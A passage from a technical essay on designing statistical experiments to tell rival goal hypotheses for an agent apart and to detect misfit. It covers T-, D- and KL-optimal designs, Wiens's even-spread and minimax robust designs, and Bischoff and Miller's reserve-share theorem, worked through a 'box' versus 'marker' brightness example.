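When k is ½, a third of the tests go to the middle, which gives the 20/20/20 allocation. This is also the D-optimum design for the curved model, because with equal weights the criterion multiplies the slope's noncentrality by the curve's, and the D-criterion for a quadratic maximizes the same product.

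The table shows the effect of other weights. The detection rates are for a slope of 0.4 and a curve of one standard deviation, with a known noise level and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Weight k on the curve | Tests at −1, 0, +1 | Slope efficiency | Curve efficiency | Chance of detecting the slope | Chance of detecting the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 0, 30 | 100% | 0% | 87% | none |
| 1/9 | 27, 6, 27 | 90% | 36% | 84% | 64% |
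| 1/4 | 24, 12, 24 | 80% | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| 1/3 | 23, 15, 22 | 75% | 75% | 77% | 92% |
| 1/2 | 20, 20, 20 | 67% | 89% | 72% | 95% |
| 1 | 15, 30, 15 | 50% | 100% | 59% | 97% |

The first six tests in the middle offer by far the best trade-off. They raise the chance of detecting the curve from zero to 64% and lower the chance of detecting the slope by about three percentage points. Going from 20 central tests to 30 adds two points for the curve and loses 13 for the slope. If the curve is shallower, with a depth of half a standard deviation, even the 15/30/15 design detects it only 49% of the time.

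No value of k makes an S-shape detectable, because k only moves tests among three brightnesses at which x³ and x agree.

The tester could add a cubic model. With equal weights on the slope, the curve and the S-shape, the criterion gives the D-optimum design for a cubic, which has 15 tests at each of −1, −0.45, 0.45 and 1. The chances of detection are then about 67% for the slope, 87% for the curve and 30% for the S-shape. The tester has to specify each shape to guard against, and adding one leaves fewer tests for the others. This seems workable for two or three shapes, but not for an agent that behaves oddly only in one narrow range of brightness.

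### Choosing the weight

The weight k is an exponent on an efficiency, and it sets the rate at which the tester will trade a proportional loss on one comparison for a proportional gain on the other. The criterion gives no reason to set k to the probability that both rivals are wrong, and that probability does not measure how large the misfit would be or how much it would matter to miss it.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that "marker" is right, with a slope of 0.4, and a 10% chance that the truth is a curve of known depth. The tester wants the highest overall chance of detecting whichever is present. If the curve is half a standard deviation deep, the best plan puts about one test in the middle, because the curve would be hard to detect anyway. The best plan has about 6 middle tests for a depth of one standard deviation, but only about 3 for a depth of two, since a few tests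 are enough to reveal such a deep curve. These plans correspond to k values of about 0.02, 0.11 and 0.05, though the probability of misfit is 10% in all three cases. If missing a curve of one standard deviation is ten times as bad as missing the slope, the best number of middle tests for that depth rises to about 16.

The usual reply is that k needs no interpretation. The experimenter can compute the best design for many values of k, plot each efficiency against k, and choose an acceptable point. Lecture notes from LTCC, a London centre for doctoral courses in mathematics, apply this method to a chemical reaction with two unknown rates and two unknown orders (the powers that govern how speed depends on concentration). At a weight of 0.73 on the orders, the design is about 96% efficient both for estimating the orders and for estimating all four parameters. Pukelsheim and Rosenberger, in *Experimental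 Designs for Model Discrimination*, similarly compare designs by listing their efficiencies for three separate objectives.

An experimenter can also set a floor on one criterion and maximize the other. Requiring at least 80% efficiency for the slope, then maximizing detection of the curve, gives 24, 12 and 24 tests, the same design the table gives for k = 1/4. Cook and Wong (1994) showed that this agreement is general for two criteria, so maximizing one subject to a floor on the other leads to the same designs as weighting them. Clyde and Chaloner (1996) extended the result to Bayesian designs, in which a probability distribution describes what the experimenter believes about the parameters. The link helps in checking a solution, because the constrained version has no equivalence theorem of its own, as Cheng and Yang (2019) point out. For most testers a floor is probably easier to defend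 than a weight, because it can be stated in terms other people can debate, such as "We accept a fifth less information about which goal it is."

A third option, which *Optimal designs for discriminating between dose-response models in toxicology studies* (2010) proposes for a family of nested models, is to maximize the smallest efficiency. In the marker example, this criterion selects the row where both efficiencies are 75%, with 15 tests in the middle. It removes the need to choose a weight, but valuing equal efficiencies equally is still a choice.

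May and Tommasi run the tests in batches, select a model after each batch, and give more weight to estimating a model the more often they have selected it. They prove that the procedure eventually picks the right model and that the design converges to the D-optimum design for that model. The proof assumes that one of the listed models is true. If "box", "marker" and a curve are on the list and the agent's response is S-shaped, the results of the early batches at −1, 0 and +1 look like a straight line, so the procedure settles on "marker". The later batches then move to the two ends, which gives the tester even less chance of noticing the mistake.

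Computation no longer limits the choice much. In *Compound optimal design of experiments*, Duarte, Atkinson and Oliveira (2025) divide the range of possible situations into a finite set of points, then find such designs with semidefinite programming, a standard numerical optimization method.

### Outcomes that are not normal

The squared gap is the right measure of distance when scores vary normally around their average with the same variance everywhere. Many behavioral tests have only two outcomes, such as whether the agent took the box, and then the same gap can mean different things. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir replaced the squared gap in 2007 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average, when model 1 is true, of the logarithm of the probability that model 1 gives to the outcome divided by the probability that model 2 gives to it. If the two models give a "yes" probabilities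 of p₁ and p₂, the divergence is

p₁ log(p₁/p₂) + (1 − p₁) log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)].

A true probability of 0.99 against a predicted 0.89 gives a divergence about four times as large as 0.5 against 0.6, although both gaps are 0.1. Near certainty, a single surprising outcome carries a lot of information. The KL-criterion otherwise works like the T-criterion. The experimenter gives the wrong model its best-fitting parameters, then chooses the design that maximizes the average remaining divergence. For normal outcomes with constant variance, the divergence is the squared gap divided by twice the variance, so both criteria lead to the same design.

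Tommasi's *Optimal designs for both model discrimination and parameter estimation* (2009) combines this with estimation in the DKL-criterion. Kilany (2017), in *Optimal designs for probability-based optimality, parameter estimation and model discrimination*, describes the criterion as a weighted product of up to four efficiencies, with one for discrimination when each model is treated as true and one for estimating each model. For nested models, only the larger can be treated as true, because it can always match the smaller. Kilany adds a term that favors situations with a high probability of some desired outcome, which makes sense in a clinical trial but seems a poor aim when the tester is looking for unexpected behavior. Lexvold (2015), in *DT-Optimal Designs for Probit Models in Clinical Trials*, applies the DT-criterion to probit models, which describe yes-or-no outcomes, and finds that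 the combined designs work for both discrimination and estimation.

None of this changes which possibilities the design covers. A KL-optimum design for two models of yes-or-no outcomes can also leave out the situations where both models would fail.

### When neither candidate may be true

Several proposals relax the assumption that the experimenter knows which model is true. Dette, Melas and Guchenko describe a version of the T-criterion that treats each model as true in turn and takes a weighted sum of the results. They also average over a prior distribution for the parameters, which reduces the damage from a wrong guess like the reversed slope above. An experimenter can also build a larger model that contains both rivals as special cases and estimate the parameter that distinguishes them. *Impact of the Error Structure on the Design and Analysis*, on enzyme models, warns that many such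 larger models are possible and that the choice among them is rather arbitrary. This choice matters to a tester looking for shared misfit, because the larger model determines which mixtures of the rivals the tests can reveal.

Vajjah and Duffull, in *Generalisation of T-optimality for discriminating between competing models*, set out to drop the requirement that one candidate is true. Their example is paracetamol overdose, where published reports differ on whether the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration or by a process that saturates at high doses. They built three designs, each combining the T- and D-criteria, and simulated 100 data sets for each design under each model. The design that assumed proportional removal identified the correct model in 70% of cases when that assumption was true and 13% when removal was saturable. The design that assumed saturation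 identified it in 87% of cases when its assumption was true and 40% when it was false. Their robust design, which allowed for either model, identified the correct one in 52% of cases under proportional removal and 87% under saturation.

Those results make a good case against assuming in advance which model is true. They don't show what happens when both are wrong, because one of the two models generated the data in every simulation. The robust method removes the need to know which model is true, but that isn't enough for a tester who suspects a third explanation.

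*A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* also gives neither rival a special status. The resulting designs can still be poor or useless for estimating parameters, which is the problem that led Atkinson to the DT-criterion. In the paper's examples, allowing a wide enough range of parameter values tended to spread the tests over enough distinct situations to make estimation possible without a separate criterion. A lack-of-fit test also needs extra situations, but here they are a side effect and were not chosen to detect misfit.

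Wiens (2009), in *Robust discrimination designs*, goes further by letting each rival be only approximately right and planning for the versions of the two that are hardest to tell apart. An agent that behaves roughly like "marker" then counts as "marker", but the design still doesn't account for an agent unlike either rival.

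## Reserving a share of the tests for misfit of any shape

Under Atkinson's criteria, a tester has to name every shape of misfit to guard against. Under the approach in *Designs for approximately linear regression* (Wiens, 1991), the tester states only how large a misfit has to be to matter. The best design is then the one most likely to detect whichever misfit of that size is hardest to detect. Statisticians call this a maximin design because it maximizes the minimum power. Wiens proved that this design spreads the tests evenly over all the situations.

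### Known size, unknown shape

The departure f(x) is the agent's true average effort minus the straight line that comes closest to it over the whole range of brightness. Because that line already accounts for the overall level and tilt, the averages of f(x) and x·f(x) over the range are zero. Wiens also requires the average of f(x)² over the range to be at least η², where η is the smallest misfit worth detecting. A curve, an S-shape and a bump in a narrow band all belong to this class of departures if they are large enough.

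Under an even spread, least squares finds the best line for the range itself, apart from noise, so the fitted line can't absorb any of f. With N tests and noise variance σ², the noncentrality is then

N × (average of f² over the range) / σ².

This formula depends only on the size of the departure. With sixty evenly spread tests, a departure of any shape with a root mean square of 0.3 standard deviations has a noncentrality of about 5.4, provided the departure doesn't vary much between neighboring tests.

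Any other design has some stretch of the range where tests are sparser than in the even spread. If a departure is confined to that stretch, fewer tests fall within it, so its noncentrality is lower than under the even spread, and the minimum over the class falls. If a stretch has no tests, the minimum is zero. This is the case for 20, 20 and 20 tests at −1, 0 and +1, for Box and Draper's 11, 38 and 11, and for every other design that puts all its tests at a few brightnesses.

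Wiens found a second property of the even spread and called it surprising. A misfit inflates the noise estimate taken from the fitted line. The even spread makes the smallest inflation as large as possible among departures of at least a given size, and makes the largest inflation as small as possible among departures of at most a given size. Both results follow from the formula above, in which all departures of the same size inflate the estimate equally.

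The even spread is best under Wiens's measure of a misfit's size because that measure counts every part of the range equally. Biedermann and Dette (2001), in *Optimal designs for testing the functional form of a regression*, let the tester weight some parts more heavily, and the best design then allocates tests in proportion to the weights. If a misfit among dim markers mattered twice as much as one among bright markers, the tester would spread 40 tests over the dim half of the range and 20 over the bright half. Choosing an even spread therefore means judging that misfits matter equally across the range, and the tester should be willing to defend that judgment.

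Biedermann and Dette also found that the tester needs an upper limit on the noise at every brightness. A limit on the average noise over the range isn't enough, because in the worst case the agent departs from the hypothesis in one narrow band and is also extremely erratic there. The guaranteed power to detect that departure can then shrink to zero.

### The gaps between sixty tests

Sixty tests leave gaps, so no tester can run a perfectly even spread. *Maximin power designs in testing lack of fit* (Wiens, 2019) recounts Wolfgang Bischoff's 2010 objection that the class of departures is too broad for the 1991 result to apply to real experiments. An agent's effort could lie exactly on a straight line at all sixty tested brightnesses and leave the line in between. The noncentrality would then be zero. More tests at new, evenly spaced points don't help, because another departure of the same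 size could lie entirely between those points.

Wiens had accepted the mathematical point in 1992. He holds, and repeats in 2019, that it is better to approximate a design that protects against realistic departures than to find an exact solution for an unrealistically narrow class of departures. That seems right for most agents, since it would be a remarkable coincidence for a response to return to the line at sixty points chosen in advance.

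A tester who wants more than plausibility can place the tests at random. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) takes up a suggestion by Waite and Woods and draws each test situation from a small neighborhood around a planned one. In the marker example, the tester would cut the brightness range into sixty equal slices and draw one value at random from each. For any departure f fixed beforehand, the expected average of f² over the tests then equals its average over the whole range. A fixed pattern therefore cannot consistently fall between the tests, though a particular draw may still miss it.

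### A finite list of situations

In the 2019 paper, Wiens avoids the gaps by assuming a finite list of N situations. This suits many tests of agents, where the tester chooses from a set of rooms or prompts instead of adjusting a continuous setting. The class of departures is the same as before, but with averages over the list instead of the range.

Wiens proves that the best design must put some tests in every situation on the list. If the tester leaves one out, the agent could follow the hypothesis everywhere else and do anything in that situation, and the tester would reject the hypothesis no more often than the false-alarm rate.

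It is natural to expect that the best design is also exactly even, but Wiens gives a counterexample with two situations and a model with one parameter. For an illustration with numbers, suppose a hypothesis predicts effort in proportion to the size of a reward, and the tester can offer rewards of size 1 or 2. The only possible misfit is that effort for the large reward isn't twice the effort for the small one. So the tester doubles the average score for the small reward and compares it with the average for the large one. Doubling an average doubles its noise as well, and the variance of the comparison, with a noise variance of 1, is

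4/n₁ + 1/n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests with the small and the large reward. Thirty tests of each give 0.167. Forty with the small reward and twenty with the large one give 0.150, which is the minimum for sixty tests and raises the noncentrality by 11%.

Wiens gives the general form of this example. Let α and β, with α² + β² = 1, describe the pattern that the model cannot reproduce across the two situations. The best share for the first situation is |α|/(|α| + |β|), and the even split reaches (1 + 2|αβ|)/2 of the best guaranteed noncentrality. For the rewards, |α| is twice |β|, so the even split reaches 90%. The even split is best only when |α| and |β| are equal, which happens when the model predicts efforts of the same size in both situations, as "box" does.

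The even spread can't fall far behind on a longer list. If the model has p parameters, its guaranteed noncentrality is at least

1 − p/N

of the best that any design can guarantee. For the straight line, with p = 2, this means at least 80% with ten brightnesses and 97% with sixty. The real shortfall is usually much smaller than the bound allows. Wiens computed the best designs for quadratic and cubic models on lists of 4 to 11 situations and found that they become even, to the limits of numerical accuracy, for all but very short lists.

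Wiens's formula agrees with the T-criterion when the list has only three brightnesses, −1, 0 and +1. Three averages can depart from a straight line in only one way, with the middle one too high or too low, so a curve is the only possible misfit. The formula gives the three brightnesses shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which match the 15, 30 and 15 tests that the T-criterion gives for separating a line from a curve.

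A situation's best share can also be tiny. In one of Wiens's examples, a cubic is fitted to scores at seven randomly chosen situations, six between 0.05 and 0.56 and one at −0.42. The best design gives the isolated situation 0.9% of the tests and each of the others between 13% and 19%. A cubic can match almost any score at an isolated point, so tests there can reveal little misfit. Likewise, if a goal hypothesis has a free parameter that accommodates whatever the agent does in some situation, tests in that situation can't count against it.

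With sixty tests, 0.9% is about half a test. Rounding that down to zero would leave a situation untested and reduce the guarantee from its maximum to zero. Spreading the tests evenly over the seven situations would still give 85% of the maximum.

That jump from everything to nothing happens because the class is so broad. Wiens concedes that the departures a design misses by skipping a situation "may be pathological and inconsequential", and he leaves open the problem of finding a smaller class that is still realistic and avoids this difficulty. Too narrow a class also causes problems. In *Bias Constrained Minimax Robust Designs for Misspecified Regression Models*, Wiens notes that some researchers instead cap the departure at each situation separately. The resulting designs, which aim at good estimates, put their tests at a few extreme situations and leave little opportunity to check the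 model.

A tester can use judgment to make the class smaller. If the tester believes that no misfit worth finding is narrower than a tenth of the brightness range, they can divide the range into ten equal parts, treat each as a single situation, and run six tests in each. This also provides the repeats needed to estimate the noise.

Testing every situation becomes impossible when situations have many features. Eight features with two levels each give 256 situations, so sixty tests leave out at least 196 and can't guarantee detecting a misfit of any shape. A tester can still draw situations at random. If the agent behaves oddly in 5% of all situations, sixty random draws include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and thirty draws about 79% of the time. If it behaves oddly in 1% of them, the chances are 45% and 26%. One odd situation is enough to reveal the misfit only when the agent's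 behavior has little noise, so that a single surprising score stands out.

### The reserve-share theorem

The even spread is a poor way to tell "box" from "marker", with an efficiency of only about a third. Bischoff and Miller therefore ask the tester to choose how much of the best guaranteed detection, measured by noncentrality, to keep. They prove that a design keeps at least a fraction r of it if and only if the design contains r times the even spread, which leaves a share 1 − r of the tests free for other purposes.

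Suppose a design contains r times the even spread. For any line the tester fits, the squared misses over the whole design are at least r times those over an even spread, which no line can bring below the average of f². So every departure keeps at least a fraction r of the noncentrality it has under an even spread.

For the other direction, suppose that on some stretch of the range the tests are sparser than r times the even spread. Divide that stretch into three pieces and let the agent's departure be constant on each piece and zero elsewhere. Choose the three heights, not all zero, so that the departure has no overall level or tilt. This is always possible because there are only two conditions on three heights. The departure's noncentrality is then less than r times what an even spread would give, so the promise fails. This holds however many tests lie outside the stretch, so extra tests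 in one part of the range can't make up for a shortage in another.

A design's guarantee is therefore the density of its tests, relative to an even spread, at the point where they are sparsest. If Biedermann and Dette's weights replace equal ones, the theorem holds with r times the weighted spread.

The remaining share of the tests, 1 − r, can be placed anywhere. Bischoff and Miller use it to estimate the highest coefficient of a polynomial as precisely as possible, which for a straight line means the slope. In that case, half of these tests go to each end of the range, for any r from 0 to 1. To solve the general case, they take the information from the spread tests as given and choose the remaining tests that add the most to it.

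In the marker example, the best design for the slope is also the best for separating the two rivals, so the tester can treat Bischoff and Miller's design as one that separates the rivals while reserving some tests to detect misfit. With a slope of 0.4, that design's efficiency for separating the rivals is 1 − 2r/3.

### Thirty spread, fifteen at each end

With r = 1, the tester spreads all 60 tests evenly over the range. With r = ½, the tester spreads 30 evenly over the range and puts 15 at each end. The T-criterion also puts 15 at each end, but it puts the other 30 all at brightness 0.

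Bischoff and Miller also give a rule for turning such a plan into test situations. The tester takes n equally spaced points between 0 and 1 and, for each one, finds the brightness below which the plan puts that share of the tests. For r = ½ and sixty tests, the rule gives 15 tests at −1, 15 at +1, and 30 in between, from −0.983 to 0.983 in steps of about 0.068.

The table gives the chance of detecting a slope of 0.4, a curve of one standard deviation (3 + 0.4x − x²) and the S-shape 2 − 0.4x + 0.8x³. As before, the tester knows the noise level, accepts a 5% false alarm rate and runs a separate test aimed at each shape.

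| Fraction r | Tests spread evenly | Tests at each end | Slope | Curve | S-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 87% | none | none |
| 1/4 | 15 | 22 or 23 | 81% | 71% | 13% |
| 1/2 | 30 | 15 | 72% | 86% | 20% |
| 3/4 | 45 | 7 or 8 | 59% | 85% | 22% |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 43% | 64% | 15% |

At r = ½ the tester detects the slope 72% of the time, the same as with twenty tests at each of −1, 0 and +1. The tester detects the curve less often, 86% of the time instead of 95%, but gains a small chance of detecting an S-shape and has tests in every part of the range.

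The even spread does worse than r = ½ on both the curve and the S-shape because both depart from the best line most strongly at the ends, where r = ½ puts its extra tests. The even spread is called best at detecting misfit because it does best on the least favorable shape, a departure somewhere in the interior.

Suppose the agent behaves like "marker" except between brightness 0.2 and 0.4, where its effort is two standard deviations higher. The tester doesn't know where to look, so they need a general lack-of-fit test, which compares all the averages with the line at once. With six tests at each of ten evenly spaced brightnesses, the lack-of-fit test rejects the line about 93% of the time. With three tests at each of the ten and 15 more at each end, it rejects the line about 61% of the time. A design with all its tests at −1, 0 and +1 cannot detect the departure.

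A general test is less likely to detect a particular departure than a test aimed at it, because it has to allow for noise in every average, including those where the agent does nothing unusual. With ten brightnesses and six tests at each, a statistical test aimed at the curve detects a depth of one standard deviation about 61% of the time, and the general test about 30%. For the design with 15 extra tests at each end, the figures are 86% and 50%. Noncentrality alone can't show this difference, because it measures the size of a departure and not how many other departures the same test has to cover. Dividing the range more finely lowers the general test's detection rate further. If all sixty brightnesses differ and the tester treats each score as its own average, the general test detects the curve only about 13% of the time, even with a known noise level. Biedermann and Dette study tests that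 avoid treating every score separately, for example by drawing a smooth curve through the scores and measuring its distance from the line.

A tester would probably run both kinds, with one or two tests aimed at the likely shapes of misfit and a general one for the rest. The tester would then set stricter cut-offs to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

### Other models and other uses of the free share

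If the tester fits a curve instead of a line, the free tests go to three places. Bischoff and Miller's design for estimating the curve consists of r times the even spread plus shares of

1/4 − r/6 at each end and 1/2 − 2r/3 in the middle.

At r = ½ this gives 30 spread tests and 10 each at −1, 0 and +1. As r grows, the share in the middle shrinks faster than the shares at the ends, because the spread already puts many tests near the center. The middle share reaches zero at r = 3/4, when the ends get 1/8 each. For larger r the formula gives a negative number of tests in the middle. *Efficient lack of fit designs that are optimal* (Bischoff and Miller, 2006) works out the designs for r close to 1.

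A cubic model has a similar solution up to r = 5/6, with free tests at ±1 and ±½. At r = ½ the tester spreads 30 tests, adds 7 at each end and 8 at each of −½ and +½, and detects the S-shape about 27% of the time. The T-criterion's design for the same comparison detects it 34% of the time but gives no guarantee of detecting other shapes.

The tester can use the free share in any way, because the guarantee about misfit depends only on the reserved share. *D-optimally Lack-of-Fit-Test-efficient Designs and Related Simple Designs* applies the D-criterion to the free share, so that those tests help estimate all the parameters together. For a straight line the result is the same as before, with half the free tests at each end. For a curved model with r = ½, about 14 free tests go at each end and only 2 in the middle, compared with 10 at each of the three places. When the rivals are not nested,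 the tester can give the free tests to the situations where their predictions differ most.

Bischoff and Miller claim that with any r above zero, a tester who keeps adding tests will eventually detect every fixed departure in their class, which is restricted to functions that don't oscillate without limit. They say the earlier designs, including Box and Draper's and those that add a higher-degree polynomial to the list of models, miss some departures however many tests the tester runs. This advantage is modest with a budget of sixty, as the 20% for the S-shape shows.

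The theorem makes the choice of r easy to discuss. With r = ½, for example, the sixty tests are as good against the worst case as thirty evenly spread ones. But the theorem doesn't help in deciding which value to choose.

### After the tester rejects both goals

Under the rule Bischoff and Miller attach to their designs, the tester uses all the data to estimate the model's parameters unless the lack-of-fit test rejects the model. If it does, the data are "useless for inference" on those parameters.

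The first half of the rule is sound in one respect: if the noise is normal and the line is right, passing the check doesn't bias the estimated slope, because the gaps between scores and line are statistically independent of it. This holds even though using the same scores to check a model and then to estimate it often distorts the estimate. But a wrong model may also pass. At r = ½ the general test misses the curve about half the time, so a tester who then reports "marker" still has to say how large a misfit could have gone undetected.

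The second half depends on the idea that a slope has no meaning once the straight line is wrong. But Wiens defines the parameters as those of the line closest to the truth over the range, which exists whether or not the model holds. Estimating this line takes care with a mixed design. For the S-shape, its slope is 0.08, but fitting all sixty tests at r = ½ gives an average slope of 0.32 because half the tests are at the ends. The 30 spread tests alone give about 0.08.

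Bischoff and Miller's rule is right that, after a rejection, the tester should stop reading the slope as the strength of the agent's attraction to the marker. But the tester should keep the data, because it can help in finding a goal to replace the two that failed. The averages across the range show where the line fails and in which direction. High effort in one narrow band suggests a different kind of goal from effort that peaks in the middle and falls off on both sides. This is also where spreading the tests across the range proves worthwhile, since a rejection from only three brightnesses shows little more than whether the middle is too high or too low.

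A new hypothesis suggested by those averages will fit them well, partly because it came from them, so the tester needs fresh tests to check it. One way to save some is to run the spread tests first. If thirty of them contradict the line, the tester can use the other thirty to check whatever the pattern suggests, instead of running them at the ends to compare two wrong goals more precisely. But the early check is much weaker. With a statistical test aimed at the curve, thirty spread tests detect it about 37% of the time, compared with 86% for the full sixty. A tester who finds nothing halfway should therefore check again at the end, with cut-offs that allow for looking twice.

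## Wiens's minimax designs for models that are only roughly right

An even spread of tests gives the best guarantee of detecting a misfit of unknown shape. A tester may also want the fitted model to predict reasonably well when a misfit goes undetected, a problem Peter Huber took up in 1975. Box and Draper had mainly considered polynomial departures. According to *Model-Robust Designs for Quantile Regression* (2014), Huber instead looked for the design that minimizes the largest mean squared error a fitted straight line could have. Wiens extended the approach to several variables in 1990 and 1992, and later to the choice between two rival models.

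These designs are called minimax. The planner assumes, for each candidate design, that the agent departs from the model in whatever way damages that design most, and then picks the design for which this damage is smallest.

### The worst departure for a given design

As before, f(x) is the agent's true average effort minus the line closest to it, and its shape is unknown. Here the average of f² over the range is at most η², whereas for lack-of-fit tests it was at least η².

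Let m(x) be the density of tests at brightness x relative to an even spread, so that m is 2 where tests are twice as dense. For a symmetric design, the departure shifts the height of the fitted line by the average of f over the tests, which is the average of m(x)f(x) over the range. The average of f over the range is zero, so this shift equals the average of (m(x) − 1)f(x). For a given size of f, the shift is largest when f is proportional to m(x) − 1, so the worst agent is above the line where the tests are dense and below it where they are sparse.

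The squared shift plus the average of f² comes to at most η²M, where M is the average of m(x)² over the range. (A departure can also tilt the line, but for the designs below that does less harm.) M is 1 for an even spread and larger for every other design. The error due to noise is Box and Draper's V = 1 + 1/(3c), with c again the average of x² over the tests. With N tests and noise variance σ², the largest mean squared error is proportional to

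L = (1 − ν)V + νM, where ν = Nη²/(σ² + Nη²).

The weight ν is 0 for a tester who trusts the line completely and approaches 1 as possible misfit grows relative to noise. Because ν increases with N, the same suspected misfit should get more weight in a larger experiment.

In *Robustness of Design*, Wiens describes how to find the best straight-line design in two stages, first minimizing the bias term for a fixed c and then choosing c. The solution has the form

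m(x) = a + bx², or zero wherever that would be negative.

Heo, Schmuland and Wiens give the same form in *Restricted Minimax Robust Designs for Misspecified Regression Models*. They note that the design approaches an even spread when only bias matters, and two equal groups at the ends when only variance matters.

### Sixty tests, from all variance to all bias

The next table applies this to the marker, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The "misfit" column gives the η for each weight. The last two columns give the chances of detecting a slope of 0.4 and a curve of one standard deviation, each with a test aimed at it.

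| Weight ν | Misfit η | Where the sixty tests go | V above its minimum | M | Slope | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 at each end | 0% | no limit | 87% | none |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | all beyond ±0.77 | 4% | 5.9 | 82% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | all beyond ±0.50 | 9% | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| 0.13 | 0.05 | 7 or 8 between −½ and ½, density rising with x² | 17% | 1.8 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 23 between −½ and ½, 2.4 times as dense at the ends as in the center | 35% | 1.08 | 52% | 68% |
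| 0.84 | 0.30 | 28 between −½ and ½, nearly even | 45% | 1.01 | 46% | 65% |
| 1 | no limit | even spread | 50% | 1 | 43% | 64% |

A rule like Bischoff and Miller's turns the density for ν = 0.13 into thirty tests on each side of the center. They run from ±0.26 to ±0.99, with most toward the ends.

A misfit with a root mean square of 0.05 standard deviations is far too small to detect with sixty tests, yet guarding against it already moves some of them from the two ends well into the interior. This is because the class limits only the average of f². If all the tests were at two brightnesses, the agent could depart far from the line at those brightnesses and nowhere else, and the bias would have no limit. An agent that behaved this way would be odd, so the table probably overstates how much a tester who suspects only a small misfit should spread the tests.

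A curve of one standard deviation has a root mean square of 0.30, which corresponds to ν = 0.84. The best c is then about 0.36, the same value that Box and Draper's formula gives for that curve. The two formulas agree because, when m(x) is positive over the whole range, the worst departure, m(x) − 1, is itself a curve. Box and Draper's design reaches that c with 11, 38 and 11 tests, which make the curve easy to detect. The minimax design spreads its tests nearly evenly to reach the same c, so no other misfit of that size can cause a larger error than the curve does.

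The drawback is a lower chance of detecting the curve, 65% instead of 96%. No value of ν raises that chance above about 68%, because L measures prediction error, not the chance of noticing that the line is wrong. For a tester worried only about a curve, twenty tests at each of −1, 0 and +1 are better than the design for ν = 0.13, because they detect both the slope and the curve more often.

In *Bias Constrained Minimax Robust Designs for Misspecified Regression Models*, Wiens reports simulations in which designs of this type greatly reduced prediction error when departures from the assumed model were large enough to ruin the classical designs but small enough that the usual tests generally missed them. This is a good reason to use minimax designs when the tester has to rely on a model that may be slightly wrong, but a much weaker one when the tester wants to learn that the model is wrong.

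### Weights, outliers and harder models

The same paper shows how weighting the scores can remove the effect of any departure on the fitted line. The tester makes the density of tests proportional to √(1 + 3x²), which is twice as high at the ends as in the center, and weights each score in inverse proportion to that density. M is then 1, as with an even spread, but V is 43% above its minimum instead of 50%. The improvement is small but adds no bias, and a tester who cares mostly about bias does better with this method than with ordinary least squares.

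Wiens (1994), in *Robust designs for approximately linear regression*, worked out designs for M-estimation, a fitting method that gives outlying scores less influence than least squares does. He concentrated on small departures and on the case of fitting a plane when the true response also has quadratic terms. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, extend the minimax theory to this method and say that earlier work dealt almost exclusively with least squares. M-estimation carries a risk when testing agents, because an extreme score may be noise but may also be the only sign that the agent does something unusual in one situation. Reducing that score's influence makes the fitted line steadier but can hide the unusual behavior.

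Exact solutions are hard to find once the model is more complicated than a straight line. Heo and colleagues could not solve even the quadratic case directly, so they searched only among densities of a simple polynomial form. Where they could compare, these designs did almost as well as the unrestricted ones. They also offer a rough rule, which is to spread the tests that the classical design repeats at each point over distinct points nearby. Wiens repeats this rule in *Robustness of Design* as a sensible and nearly optimal shortcut.

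For the marker, the rule means running thirty tests near each end of the range instead of exactly at it. This protects the line from a departure that occurs only at the two extremes. It hardly helps the tester find a curve, as the rows for ν = 0.01 and 0.05 show, because the middle of the range is still untested. Using distinct points instead of repeats also removes the estimate of pure error, unless the tester treats neighboring brightnesses as one situation.

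### A limit on bias instead of a weight

A tester needs η to calculate ν, but η is the size of a misfit nobody has observed. Wiens usually advises choosing ν according to how much the experimenter worries about bias compared with noise, which invites the objection that any choice is arbitrary. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (December 2025) partly answers this objection. A tester can instead limit the maximum bias and minimize the variance, or limit the variance and minimize the maximum bias. Wiens proves that the minimax designs solve both problems, with ν chosen to fit the limit, and that every minimax design solves both for some pair of limits.

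To prove this, suppose another design had a smaller variance and no more bias than the minimax design for some ν. Its weighted sum (1 − ν)V + νM would then be smaller too, which is impossible because the minimax design has the smallest sum. The same argument works with variance and bias swapped.

Wiens illustrates the theorem with a straight line and forty equally spaced brightnesses from −1 to +1. Spreading the tests evenly gives a scaled variance of 80 and a scaled maximum bias of 1, while putting half the tests at each end gives about 54 and 20. The minimax design for ν = 0.28 has a variance of 55.5 and a maximum bias of 6.06, according to Wiens's own copy of the paper. Compared with testing only at the ends, this design has about 3% more variance and 70% less worst-case bias, a trade that is hard to object to even if one would choose a different ν.

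Wiens's 0.28 corresponds to about 0.01 in the table above, because he sums the squared departures over the forty brightnesses and the table averages them over the range. The variance and bias of the chosen design relative to their minimums don't depend on that convention, which is a good reason to discuss those and let the computer find ν.

For the marker, a tester could accept at most 10% more variance than thirty tests at each end would give, which requires a c of at least 0.71. The best design then puts all sixty tests beyond about ±0.47 and has an M of 2.7, so the worst departure leaves a mean squared bias 2.7 times the part that no straight line could remove. None of this requires guessing η. Limiting V also preserves the tester's ability to tell "box" from "marker", because V and the chance of detecting the slope both depend only on c. Here, the tester would detect a slope of 0.4 about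 74% of the time.

The theorem replaces a weight that is hard to interpret with a limit that people can discuss, much as a floor on efficiency does for Atkinson's criteria. Someone still has to choose the limit. Whether 2.7 times the unavoidable bias is acceptable depends on how large that bias is, so the question of η returns in a milder form. Neither limit concerns the chance of finding out that both goals are wrong, and the tester who accepted 10% more variance would detect the curve only about a third of the time.

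Rounding can also break a limit that the theoretical design meets. When Wiens rounded the design for ν = 0.28 to ten tests, the weighted sum rose by only about 1%, but the maximum bias rose from 6.06 to 10.4, which would break a limit set near 6. With whole numbers of tests, both the bias and the variance jump as ν changes, so some limits may not match any value of ν exactly. Sixty tests can be divided more finely than ten, but the tester should still check the limit after rounding.

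### Two rivals with room for error

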